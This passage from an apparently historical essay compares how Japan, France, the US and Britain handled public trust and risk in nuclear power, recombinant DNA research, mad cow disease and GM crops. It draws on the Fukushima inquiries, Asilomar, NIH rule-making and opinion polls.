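Their most useful partner was Matsutaro Shoriki, who owned the Yomiuri newspaper and a television station. The historian Ran Zwigenberg, in *The Coming of a Second Sun* (2012), writes that Shoriki was interested in nuclear power mainly as a way to resist communism. Shoriki's lieutenant, Hidetoshi Shibata, recalled telling an American contact that Japan had a saying about controlling poison with poison, and that the good side of nuclear power could "smash anti-nuclear sentiment". Shoriki's companies and the United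 States Information Agency then put on exhibitions that drew more than 2.5 million visitors across Japan. The Yomiuri and other papers ran almost daily articles about atomic trains, atomic planes and "another sun". Shoriki, the country's leading publicist for nuclear power, soon became the cabinet minister responsible for developing it.

The Americans hesitated to hold an exhibition in Hiroshima because it might remind visitors of the bomb. In January 1955 a US congressman, Sidney Yates, had proposed building a reactor in the city. The mayor welcomed the idea, but the local branch of the main anti-bomb movement objected that a reactor might serve military purposes or become a target in another war. Eisenhower's administration did not support the plan, and it lapsed.

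The exhibition nevertheless opened in Hiroshima's peace museum on 27 May 1956, after the city had removed more than 2,000 relics of the bombing to make room. Over 100,000 people came. They saw a full-scale model of a research reactor and used mechanical arms to write "peace" with a brush. The official brochure never mentioned the atomic bomb. Ichiro Moritaki, a leading campaigner, complained that the exhibition did not explain what would happen if a reactor malfunctioned or where the waste would go. Disney's film for American audiences left out both subjects too. Yet in August Moritaki called for atomic power to serve human happiness, a statement he later regretted. The main organisation of bomb survivors also endorsed nuclear energy.

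Zwigenberg argues that Washington and a conservative elite did not simply impose nuclear power on Japan. Hiroshima's leaders had presented the city since the war as reborn through science, and some Japanese argued that victims of the bomb had a special right to the benefits of atomic energy. The survivors' organisation was also seeking compensation and needed to avoid alienating conservative politicians who favoured nuclear power. It is harder to tell how many ordinary visitors changed their minds, because much of the evidence comes from the local press, and the city's main newspaper sponsored the exhibition and had stopped publishing critical articles.

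### Paying the host towns

General enthusiasm for nuclear power did not make people want a reactor nearby. By the early 1970s farmers and fishing cooperatives were resisting many proposed sites, so in 1974 the government of Kakuei Tanaka passed three laws to pay host communities. The state taxed every unit of electricity that utilities sold and gave part of the money to towns near power plants, which spent it on roads, schools and public halls. Property tax from a new plant brought in more. Much of this income shrank as the plant aged, so towns had a reason to ask for another reactor.

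The jobs lasted longer than the grants. DW reported in 2025 that people in such communities often had to choose between moving to Tokyo, working for local government and taking a job at the plant. Residents who still objected could sue, but they rarely won. Before 2011, higher courts overturned the only two rulings against reactors. Even so, each case made utilities and officials defend the safety of existing plants under oath.

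### How the safety myth bound the experts

The safety myth began as a way to win over host towns, but it later limited what engineers and regulators could do. The fullest account is the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). The parliamentary commission, usually called NAIIC, interviewed 1,167 people and had legal power to demand documents.

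Japanese utilities and regulators had promised for years that nuclear power was safe. After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, other countries began to require equipment and procedures for severe accidents, in which the core melts. Imposing the same rules on existing Japanese plants would have implied that they were not already safe enough. Opponents could have quoted the rules in court, and a judge or a governor might have asked why a reactor should run before it met them. NAIIC found that utilities lobbied against such rules to avoid lawsuits and costly changes to running reactors. Regulators, committed to the same assurances of safety, were reluctant to write the rules.

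The Nuclear Safety Commission, the government's senior advisory body on reactor safety, therefore left severe-accident measures to the operators' expertise. A panel set out this approach in 1991, and the commission adopted it the next year. The utilities prepared for equipment failures and operator errors but not for earthquakes and tsunamis, although Japan is one of the most earthquake-prone countries. Some of the emergency equipment they installed was weaker than the equipment for normal operation.

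Regulators dealt with the loss of electric power in a similar way. A reactor needs cooling for days after it shuts down, and most cooling systems need electricity. In its design guide, the Nuclear Safety Commission told utilities they need not consider a long power failure, because they could count on repairing the lines or starting the emergency generators. NAIIC found that regulators had told operators to disregard a complete blackout, then asked them to write the justification. The regulator failed to answer several requests for the evidence, and NAIIC obtained it only by using its legal powers.

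Haruki Madarame, an engineer at the University of Tokyo, used the same reasoning in court in 2007, when he testified for the owner of the Hamaoka plant in a lawsuit by residents. When the residents' lawyer asked about two emergency generators failing together, Madarame replied that nobody could build anything if designers had to assume every such combination. This is correct as a general point about engineering, but the generators' failures were not independent, because a tsunami could flood them all at once. Madarame chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission when a tsunami flooded the generators at Fukushima.

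The fear of alarming people harmed emergency planning most directly. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission began revising its disaster guidelines to match new international standards. According to NAIIC, the commission worried that residents who had repeatedly heard that nuclear power was safe would ask why they now needed more protection, and that their doubts would harm a project to burn plutonium fuel. The commission had not finished the revision five years later. National drills left out severe accidents and combined disasters. The drills relied on software that forecast the path of a radioactive plume, but the forecasts were unreliable without readings from the damaged plant. Of 10,633 evacuees who answered NAIIC's survey, fewer than 15 percent had taken part in a nuclear evacuation drill, and fewer than 10 percent had ever been told that an accident was possible.

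Nobody had warned these people, so it was the officials and companies who were complacent. TEPCO, the utility that owned Fukushima Daiichi, listed losing public trust among the risks to its nuclear business but never listed a severe accident. In October 2012 the company admitted it had feared that new severe-accident measures would alarm host towns and help its opponents in court.

### Where the Fukushima inquiries differ

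On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and a tsunami flooded the site to about 14 metres above sea level, some four metres above the ground around the older reactors. The water disabled most of the generators and, at several units, the batteries and electrical panels. The government ordered about 146,500 people to leave. Only a fifth of the host town's residents knew of the accident when the first national evacuation order came. Sixty hospital and nursing-home patients died that month from complications of the evacuation, whereas United Nations scientists later found no harm to residents' health that they could attribute directly to radiation. Better drills might therefore have saved more lives than any reduction in the radioactive release.

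The government's own inquiry, chaired by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, agreed with NAIIC that the safety myth had left the country unprepared. In his *Comments at the Press Conference by Chairperson of the Committee Dr. Hatamura* (2012), Hatamura said that promoters had created the myth "to smooth over public unease", and that once the Nuclear Safety Commission had dismissed the possibility of a long power loss, nobody thought it could happen.

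But the two inquiries blamed different failings. The government panel's report, as quoted in Rappler's *Japan, TEPCO ignored nuclear accident risks*, concluded that utilities and officials could not see the danger as real because they were "bound by a myth of nuclear safety". NAIIC thought they had recognised the danger. Regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, and NAIIC accused them of collusion and deliberate delay. The record on tsunamis supports NAIIC's view. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, and the company responded by asking for further study.

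The Cabinet Secretariat of Japan's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, part of the government inquiry's evidence, describes how officials repeatedly postponed dealing with earthquake risk. Chairman Kondo, who led a committee on safety goals from 2001, told investigators that methods for calculating this risk were already good enough to use. He planned to require them in the second round of ten-yearly safety reviews. In 2002 regulators learned that TEPCO had falsified inspection records, and checking records became their priority. They made the reviews compulsory but stopped evaluating the utilities' risk calculations. In October 2008 a group of experts met to discuss one new reactor and urged planning for earthquakes, fires and floods. The group met only once, and the Nuclear Safety Commission's chairman said he would return to its opinions later.

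Kondo also recalled critics who could not accept nuclear power unless a large accident was as unlikely as a giant meteorite striking Tokyo. Officials had encouraged that demand by promising safety without qualification, and the demand then made it hard to publish any honest estimate of the accident risk.

The inquiries also disagreed about the cause of the accident. The government's investigators attributed the loss of emergency power to flooding. NAIIC argued that the earthquake might already have damaged the oldest reactor, since workers had seen water leaking inside its building and one generator might have failed before the tsunami arrived. The disagreement mattered for every other plant in Japan, because a higher sea wall would not protect pipes from shaking. Later studies by Japan's new regulator in 2014 and the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2015 supported the tsunami explanation,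 though nobody could yet inspect all the equipment.

NAIIC's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the Fukushima accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed obedience and reluctance to question authority. That explanation is doubtful because the Kemeny Commission had found much the same confidence behind Three Mile Island in the United States, a country with a very different reputation. The double mandate is a more plausible common cause, because Japan's safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan created a separate regulator, the NRA, in 2012. The NRA's *Outline of New Regulatory Requirements For Light Water Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) made severe-accident equipment, procedures and drills legal requirements.

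### The Messmer plan and the French engineers

On 6 March 1974 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced on television that the country would order thirteen large reactors within two years. Oil prices had roughly quadrupled in a few months, and nuclear plants then supplied less than a tenth of French electricity. Parliament did not vote on the plan. The government had taken it largely from an advisory commission of officials, industrialists and managers from the state's atomic research agency and the state utility, Électricité de France (EDF).

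EDF had held a near monopoly since 1946. It chose one basic American design, which a French company built under licence, and ordered the reactors in series so that engineers could apply lessons from one plant to the next. More than 50 came into service between 1977 and the early 1990s. Many leaders of the ministry, the research agency and EDF had trained at the same state engineering schools, and they presented the programme as a matter of national independence. As in Japan, the safety regulator was part of the industry ministry. EDF also paid large local business taxes to the towns that hosted reactors.

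The plan met more resistance than its later reputation suggests. In 1975 some 400 scientists urged the public to refuse new plants until people knew more about the risks. Police killed a demonstrator with a grenade in 1977 during a protest against a breeder reactor at Creys-Malville. Residents of Plogoff in Brittany fought riot police in 1980 during an official inquiry into a proposed plant, and President François Mitterrand cancelled the plant after his election in 1981. His government kept most of the remaining programme, although many of his supporters had expected a pause and a national debate.

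### The Chernobyl cloud

The most damaging official statement in the French programme was about the Chernobyl reactor, more than 1,500 kilometres away, which exploded on 26 April 1986. The wind carried radioactive material across Europe, and it reached France at the end of the month. On 30 April a television forecaster showed a stop sign at the French border and said that high pressure would keep the cloud away. On 6 May the agriculture ministry declared that distance had totally spared French territory from the fallout. Meanwhile, West German authorities were warning people about milk and leafy vegetables.

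Pierre Pellerin, who led the state's radiation protection service, was widely blamed, and many people wrongly remember him saying that the cloud had stopped at the border. His service had reported a rise in radioactivity by 1 May and insisted that it did not threaten health. Later research found no clear increase in French thyroid cancers due to the fallout, and French courts dismissed the criminal case against him. The claim that the danger was small is therefore fairly well supported, but the ministry's claim that there was no fallout was false. The service's national averages also hid much heavier deposits in Corsica and parts of eastern France, so residents there could not judge their own exposure.

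Citizens responded by taking their own measurements. In 1986 campaigners founded two independent laboratories, CRIIRAD in the Rhône valley and ACRO in Normandy, which test soil, water and food for radioactivity. Local information commissions, in which councillors, unions, environmental groups and experts question plant operators, had existed at some sites since a 1981 government circular, but no law guaranteed them until 2006. That law also created an independent regulator. ANCCLI (2026), the commissions' national association, describes a gradual shift from official publicity towards a public right to take part. The commissions can demand information and publish their own views, but they cannot stop a plant.

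### Support before and after the accidents

In Japan, support for nuclear power had fallen and recovered once before the Fukushima accident. In the late 1970s, more than half of respondents to Asahi newspaper polls favoured expansion. In August 1986, after Chernobyl, opponents outnumbered supporters by 41 to 34 percent. By 2009, a government survey found about 60 percent in favour of expansion, although most of them wanted it done "cautiously". Three months after Fukushima, 74 percent of respondents to an Asahi poll wanted to phase out nuclear power gradually.

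Japan's last running reactor stopped for a scheduled inspection in September 2013, and none restarted until August 2015, after a review under the new safety rules. The Asahi has polled people about restarting reactors since 2013. Opinion changed little for most of a decade and then shifted quickly, according to its results as reported in World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* and NAMPA's *Over Half of Japanese Support Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026).

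| Asahi poll | Restart reactors | Oppose restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2021 | about 30% | 50–60% |
| 2022 | 38% | 47% |
| February 2023 | 51% | 42% |
| February 2026 | 51% | 35% |

Support was no higher in 2026 than in 2023, but opposition fell and the share without an opinion roughly doubled. Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with 45 percent for restarts in December 2025, slightly fewer than in July 2022, and 29 percent undecided. Accepting old reactors also doesn't mean wanting new ones. In an August 2022 Asahi poll, 58 percent opposed Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's proposal to consider building more, according to Jeong's *Japanese Government's 'Consideration of New and Expanded Nuclear Power Plants'*.

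Politicians followed the change. Adnkronos' *15 Years On* (2026) reports that Japan's largest opposition party dropped its call for zero nuclear power before the February 2026 election, and that its new alliance still lost heavily. In January 2026, TEPCO restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the first it had restarted since the Fukushima accident.

French support for new plants was weak for most of the programme's history. An official survey has asked since 1977 whether more should be built, and L'Echo du Mardi's *Les Français plus que jamais favorables à l'énergie nucléaire* puts average agreement over that period at 24 percent. Chernobyl reduced support further but did not end the programme. Just after Fukushima, a poll for the French Greens found about 70 percent in favour of leaving nuclear power, most of them preferring to do so over 25 or 30 years, while one for EDF found 55 percent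 against the Greens' demand to leave it. Many people apparently wanted to give up nuclear power eventually, but not soon.

Agreement with building more plants then reached 44 percent in 2021 and 50 percent in 2022, and the share wanting to close plants fell from 38 to 19 percent in two years. Toluna Harris Interactive's *Les Français et le nucléaire* (2025) found 75 percent in favour of nuclear electricity, including 86 percent of men and 66 percent of women. An industry group commissioned that poll, and the question did not mention new plants, so the result is not comparable with the older series.

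Despite this support, the French are still aware of the risk. The safety authority, ASNR (2025), found that 83 percent wanted operators to protect plants even against very improbable dangers. But *La perception des risques par les Français* (Lutun, 2025), which presents the same survey, reports that only 9 percent named nuclear risks as one of their two main worries, compared with 39 percent for the cost of living.

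### Why the two countries fared differently

The simplest explanation for the difference in public opinion between Japan and France is that Japan had a severe accident at home. This fits the reaction in 2011, when Japanese people saw their neighbours lose their towns and the French saw it only on television. But distance alone does not prevent a backlash, since Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and Germany shut eight reactors within months of Fukushima.

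France may also have been lucky. Historians might now describe a French safety myth if the flood at the Blayais plant near Bordeaux in December 1999 had done more damage. A storm caused the flood, which disabled pumps that two of the plant's reactors needed for safety. EDF had known that it should raise the dyke but had postponed the work. Generators kept the reactors cool, and EDF then improved flood defences at its other plants.

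Both countries depended on imported energy, so that dependence cannot explain the difference between them, but it does help to explain why support recovered in both at about the same time. In the 2023 Asahi poll, 81 percent of Japanese said that energy costs had become a greater burden after Russia invaded Ukraine. Free Malaysia Today's *Most Japanese back nuclear power for first time since Fukushima* (2022) reports a Nikkei newspaper poll of March 2022 in which 53 percent backed restarts "if safety can be ensured", up from 44 percent six months earlier. Kishida's push for new reactors came five months after that poll, so new state promotion did not start the recovery. In France, opposition was already falling in 2021, when gas prices had begun to rise but before the invasion. Concern about climate change and President Emmanuel Macron's turn towards new reactors may have contributed.

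Trust in engineers is harder to test, because a long run without disasters both depends on trust and builds it. When Lutun's survey asked who should monitor the surroundings of a hazardous site, 36 percent of the French chose a committee of scientific experts, 30 percent the public authorities, and 8 percent the operator. The French respected expertise but did not trust EDF blindly. The Japanese had also trusted their engineers, so the more important difference may be what the engineers could say to each other. From the early 1980s EDF wrote procedures for accidents beyond the design limits, and after Chernobyl it fitted its reactors with filters that would let operators release pressure from a damaged building while trapping much of the radioactivity. French officials could mislead the public about the Chernobyl cloud and still plan for a meltdown. In Japan, the safety rules themselves reflected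 the reassurances given to the public.

French opponents of nuclear power had few ways to block it. This explains why the plants kept running, but it explains less about what the French thought of them. The government controlled the utility and needed neither a parliamentary vote nor local consent, so it could build for decades with only a minority in favour of more plants. Macron announced six new reactors in February 2022, eight months before the official public debate on them began. Japan's opponents were just as weak before the 2011 accident. Afterwards they could use a custom that had once helped the promoters, in which utilities sought the agreement of host towns and governors. Some governors withheld their agreement, and judges ordered several reactors to stop. National governments favoured restarts from the end of 2012, yet utilities had restarted only 14 reactors by the end of 2024.

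## Recombinant DNA research in the United States

In 1974, American biologists working with recombinant DNA published their fears in leading journals before anyone had been harmed, whereas most government experts in the nuclear programmes had kept any doubts internal while their governments reassured the public. By 1978, most leading figures in the recombinant DNA debate thought the danger was small. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funded much of the research, then began to loosen the safety rules it had written. The reassurance about recombinant DNA turned out to be largely right, but historians and participants still dispute whether the evidence at the time justified it.

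### What the scientists feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, besides their main chromosome. Researchers use an enzyme to cut a loop open, and a piece of DNA from another organism, cut in the same way, sticks to the loose ends. They then put the enlarged loop back into a bacterium, which copies it whenever it divides. The result is still a bacterium, and Talbot notes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the foreign DNA usually adds less than one part in a thousand to what was there before.

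The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard of the plan and telephoned Berg to object that the altered bacteria might spread cancer if they escaped and settled in people's intestines. Berg postponed that part of the work. SV40 had already contaminated some early polio vaccine, and by 1973 the several million people who received it showed no sign of unusual cancer rates. But nobody had data on bacteria that carried the virus's genes.

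In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made the recombinant DNA technique simple enough for ordinary laboratories. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that scientists began phoning Paul Berg to ask for materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment", and that he often found they had not considered the dangers at all.

### The moratorium and the Asilomar conference

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to produce toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself. They also asked NIH to set up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines. Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists around the world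 observed the moratorium, although many resented it.

About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH's director later that year, used tapes and interviews to reconstruct the meeting in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He describes a group of experts on genes who knew rather little about epidemics. When one panel proposed strict controls, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked which of its members had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience.

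James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, now wanted the moratorium lifted without special restrictions. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, wanted experiments with animal viruses to wait for safer carriers. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, suggested resolving the dispute with "biological containment", in which researchers use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last evening, lawyers explained who might be liable if someone fell ill. The next morning, only four or five people voted against the organisers' statement.

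The statement matched the precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk. The organisers admitted in the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that these estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They had deliberately left ethics off the agenda. Berg and Singer defend this decision, arguing that time was short and the applications in question were still remote. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, told the scientists that they were "not competent" to weigh risks against benefits for society. Capron later told Michigan Public (2025) that worry had brought the participants together, but that most were excited about doing the work.

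### NIH as funder and rule-maker

NIH had paid most of the conference's costs. Its new advisory committee met the day after the conference ended and adopted the statement as interim rules, and in mid-1976 the agency issued full guidelines. These set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Three levels of biological containment specified how weak the host organism had to be. The guidelines required a minimum combination of the two for each type of experiment and banned some experiments altogether. Institutions that received NIH money had to follow the guidelines, and other federal agencies soon adopted them, but private companies did not have to.

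NIH therefore had a double mandate, much like the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). By January 1980 it was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects, so strict rules would slow work it had chosen to support. The advisory committee initially consisted of 14 scientists. NIH added a professor of government and a bioethicist in 1976, and in 1978 it enlarged the committee to 25 voting members, at least six of them from fields such as law, public health and ethics.

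The agencies differed most in how much they disclosed. The AEC withheld its worst accident estimate for eight years. NIH held public meetings on its draft rules, published the transcripts and comment letters, and explained in print why it had accepted or rejected particular changes, so critics could dispute its reasons.

### Cambridge and Congress

On 23 June 1976, the day NIH released the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard University's plan for a containment laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had warned of incurable diseases and monsters. NIH sent Maxine Singer, one of its biochemists and an organiser of Asilomar, to explain the research. The council halted P3 and P4 experiments, a pause that lasted about six months, and appointed a board of residents to study the question.

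According to Talbot, none of the board's members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They included a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, a nurse, a social worker and an engineer. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended in January 1977 that the research be allowed under the NIH rules with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed the next month. The AEC had feared that frank discussion of the worst cases would turn people against reactors, but in Cambridge, laypeople who had heard determined critics at length still let the research proceed. A university city may have been unusually receptive, however.

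The long-term effects are less clear. Boston later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, and Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local rules enabled the industry to operate there. Hurlbut (2025) is more pessimistic in *Taking responsibility*, arguing that scientists who govern themselves may win public acquiescence for a while but eventually provoke distrust. The later opposition to crops made by the same methods is a better example of this than laboratory research in Boston, which fits the argument poorly.

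Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission of 11 members, most of them not scientists, to license laboratories. Researchers lobbied hard against such proposals. Kennedy eventually withdrew support for his bill, and none of the 16 reached the floor of either house.

### What was known when opinion changed

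Most experiments used a laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which scientists had grown in culture since the 1920s. In June 1977 NIH sponsored a workshop on K-12 in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and invited specialists in infectious disease and gut bacteria. The workshop's chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, wrote to NIH in July that the participants unanimously agreed that laboratory manipulation could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen.

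To cause an epidemic, an altered K-12 would have to escape, survive in a human gut, compete with the bacteria already there, produce something harmful and spread to other people. The workshop had evidence on several of these steps. In British experiments, volunteers had swallowed K-12, and it usually disappeared from their intestines within days. Other researchers had tried to make K-12 dangerous by adding genes from bacteria that cause dysentery, but had failed to produce a fully pathogenic strain. Their failure was strong evidence because they had been trying to produce the feared result.

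Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama had meanwhile built a weakened K-12 strain that needed nutrients rarely available outside a laboratory and was sensitive to bile. It did not survive passage through rats' guts. Curtiss had been among the most cautious scientists in 1974, when he stopped his own experiments and argued for wider restrictions than Berg's. While trying to weaken K-12, he learned how poorly even the ordinary strain survived, and in April 1977 he told NIH that, with a few exceptions, inserting foreign DNA into it posed no danger to people.

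Another discovery in 1977 weakened the case for alarm. Researchers found that stretches of DNA interrupt most animal genes, and that animal cells edit these out before making a protein. Bacteria cannot do this editing, so a random piece of animal DNA would rarely produce a working protein in them. But later that year, a team including Boyer showed that scientists could deliberately make bacteria produce an active human substance. The team built a gene chemically and used it to make *E. coli* produce somatostatin, a human hormone.

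The Falmouth consensus had limits. Some participants later wrote to NIH that they had not agreed on whether K-12 could pass its new genes to the hardier *E. coli* that live in people. A bacterium could also make a laboratory worker ill without starting an epidemic.

NIH researchers led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested the fear about tumour viruses directly. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in newborn rodents, and put its DNA into weakened *E. coli*. Mice that swallowed the bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. The researchers also put the viral DNA into a phage, a virus that attacks bacteria. Phages carrying a single copy did not infect mice. Phages carrying two copies joined end to end infected some mice after injection, probably because mouse cells could recover a complete viral genome from the double copy, but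 they did so far less efficiently than polyoma itself. In related work, some of the recombined DNA caused tumours when the team injected it into newborn hamsters.

These results were reassuring about the most feared route, from bacteria in the gut to infection, but they also showed that recombinant viral DNA could be active in an animal. The main papers appeared in March 1979, after NIH had loosened its rules. NIH had proposed the changes in September 1977 and adopted them in December 1978, lowering containment for most experiments and exempting some entirely. It issued its first proposed plan for a programme to assess the risks in April 1979, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest containment level.

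### Interests or evidence

The historian Susan Wright (2016) argues in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* that governments, companies and scientists settled the controversy by pursuing their interests, without resolving its technical problems. In her account, researchers declared the hazard small before the evidence was available because they feared legislation and saw the technique's commercial promise.

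The timing gives this argument some support. Gorbach wrote his letter while Congress was considering bills to control the research. Ten days after the letter, the New York Times ran the headline "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All", months before other scientists could read the workshop's papers. Boyer had co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. In February 1978 Berg drafted a revision of his 1974 letter, in which he reported that more than 250 studies had produced no sign of harm and argued that legislation was unnecessary and would inhibit research. Berg never published the draft, but it is strong evidence that the scientific reassessment was connected to the political aim.

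British policy further supports the argument. Britain's advisory committee included trade unionists representing laboratory workers, and until about 1978 British policy differed from American policy even though both countries had the same science. British rules then moved closer to American rules as concern about industrial competition grew.

The participants reply that they imposed strict rules because they knew little, and relaxed them as they learned more. Berg and Singer consider this a better way to regulate an uncertain hazard than waiting for an accident or keeping strict rules after the danger has proved small. They acknowledge that there was little data in 1975.

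Wright's account fits poorly with the case of Curtiss, who had favoured strict limits and changed his mind while doing safety work. It also fits poorly with the evidence from gut bacteriology, some of which predated the fear of legislation. Anderson and a colleague had presented results on K-12 at Asilomar, though Fredrickson thinks the debate there moved too fast for participants to absorb such evidence. *Darwin Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*, published in The Harvard Crimson four months before Falmouth, had already stressed how few bacterial species can cause disease. Much of the change in opinion came from listening to different experts.

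Wright's evidence explains why scientists looked for reassurance in 1977 and publicised it so quickly, but it does not show that they were wrong. There was already good evidence that K-12 would not become an epidemic germ. The evidence was weaker for tumour viruses and for gene transfer to wild bacteria. NIH held separate meetings on viruses and plant diseases before it changed the rules, but its confidence about viruses at the time rested more on expert reasoning than on published tests. NIH took a limited risk, because it relaxed containment in stages and could have tightened it again.

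### What the safety record can show

By 1995, Berg and Singer could cite millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. The calculation that the AEC's contractor applied to reactors gives a rough upper limit on the risk. If laboratories do one million experiments and none causes harm, there is 95 percent confidence that the chance of harm is below about 3 in a million per experiment. That limit would be very reassuring if the worst outcome were one sick worker, but much less so if a single failure could start an epidemic. Confidence that an experiment could not start one therefore still depends on what biologists know about K-12.

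The calculation also treats all experiments as alike and assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. Scientists did the early work under containment, so the safety record of Berg's 250 studies reflects the precautions as well as the bacteria. The record after 1980 is better evidence that K-12 itself is safe, because most of the precautions had been lifted by then.

The record also does not cover every organism. In 2001, Australian researchers added a gene for an immune-system protein to mousepox, a virus that already causes disease in mice, and the altered virus killed even many vaccinated mice. This showed that inserting a gene can make a dangerous organism worse, though it does not contradict the Falmouth finding, which was about a weak strain of gut bacteria.

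Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge Asilomar by the later absence of harm, because the participants could not have known of it. The same rule applies to the scientists who became less worried in 1977. The later record is strong evidence that they were right about the size of the risk, but whether their confidence was justified depends on the feeding tests, the failed attempts to make K-12 dangerous, and the questions about viruses they had not yet answered.

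## Genetically modified crops in Britain, the United States and China

In 1996 farmers began planting large areas with crops that companies had made using recombinant DNA, the technique that biologists had debated at Asilomar. Some maize now produced a protein that kills insects, and some soya could survive a weedkiller. The American, British and Chinese governments all supported these genetically modified (GM) crops, but the three publics reacted differently. Most Americans ate GM food without noticing. British shoppers objected so strongly that supermarkets withdrew it. Their reaction was worse because GM food arrived just as ministers had to take back years of assurances that beef was safe. People in China grew warier of the crops while the state was funding and defending them.

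### Mad cow disease and the campaign of reassurance

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986. The disease destroys the brains of cattle, and it spread through feed containing the remains of infected animals. In 1989 a committee of scientists under Richard Southwood advised the government that the risk to people appeared remote, but that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. Later that year the government banned cattle brains, spinal cords and some other organs from human food.

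In public, ministers stressed that the risk was remote and said little about the committee's warning. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera. The chief medical officer announced that everyone could safely eat British beef. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. According to *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*, Dorrell still said the risk from eating beef was now "likely to be extremely small".

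A public inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in October 2000. It found that the government had not lied, because officials believed the risk to people was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. A minister told Parliament that the inquiry had judged the campaign of reassurance a mistake and found that the announcement of March 1996 had left the public feeling betrayed (Hansard, 2000). Officials had repeatedly told people that beef was safe without explaining that BSE might pass to humans, according to The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers*. The Health Foundation notes that the inquiry called on future governments to take reasonable precautions even against unlikely risks, and to be open about them.

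The reassurance also weakened the precautions. In Britain, Phillips found that nobody had explained the possible danger to the people who enforced the safety rules, and many of them had no idea that lives might depend on those rules. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that slaughterhouses had passed as fit to eat. Japanese officials had likewise neglected evacuation drills for fear of alarming people.

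Britain's agriculture ministry both supported farmers and regulated food. Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* names the protection of beef exports as one aim of the campaign. But Phillips did not find that the ministry had favoured producers over consumers, and blamed excessive secrecy and fear of panic more than commercial motives. The new disease killed fewer than 200 people in Britain, far fewer than some scientists had feared in the 1990s. This does not justify the assurances, because nobody knew in 1990 how many people would fall ill.

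### Ministers, Pusztai and the supermarkets

On 3 April 1996, two weeks after Dorrell's statement, the European Commission authorised imports of GM soya from the American company Monsanto. British shoppers did not object to GM food at first. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001), a study for the Commission known as PABE, reports that two supermarket chains were selling a clearly labelled tomato paste made from GM tomatoes, and that it sold well. But the GM soya, which began to arrive in November 1996, came mixed with ordinary soya, and manufacturers put it into many everyday foods without a label.

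In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats and weakened their immune systems. The institute suspended him and did not renew his contract. The potatoes were experimental and not on sale. In 1999 a Royal Society panel judged the experiments too flawed to support any conclusion about harm. *The Lancet* nevertheless published some of the results that October. The journal's editor wrote in *Genetically modified food* (Horton, 2000) that the controversy exposed larger issues about trust in science and its role in policy.

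The panel's criticism of the science was sound, but many people saw the institute's treatment of Pusztai as punishment for whistle-blowing. In February 1999 a group of scientists from several countries publicly deplored how he had been treated, and GM food then stayed in the news for months. Radical environmentalists and the Townswomen's Guild both joined a campaign for a five-year freeze, and Prince Charles published ten sceptical questions in a popular newspaper.

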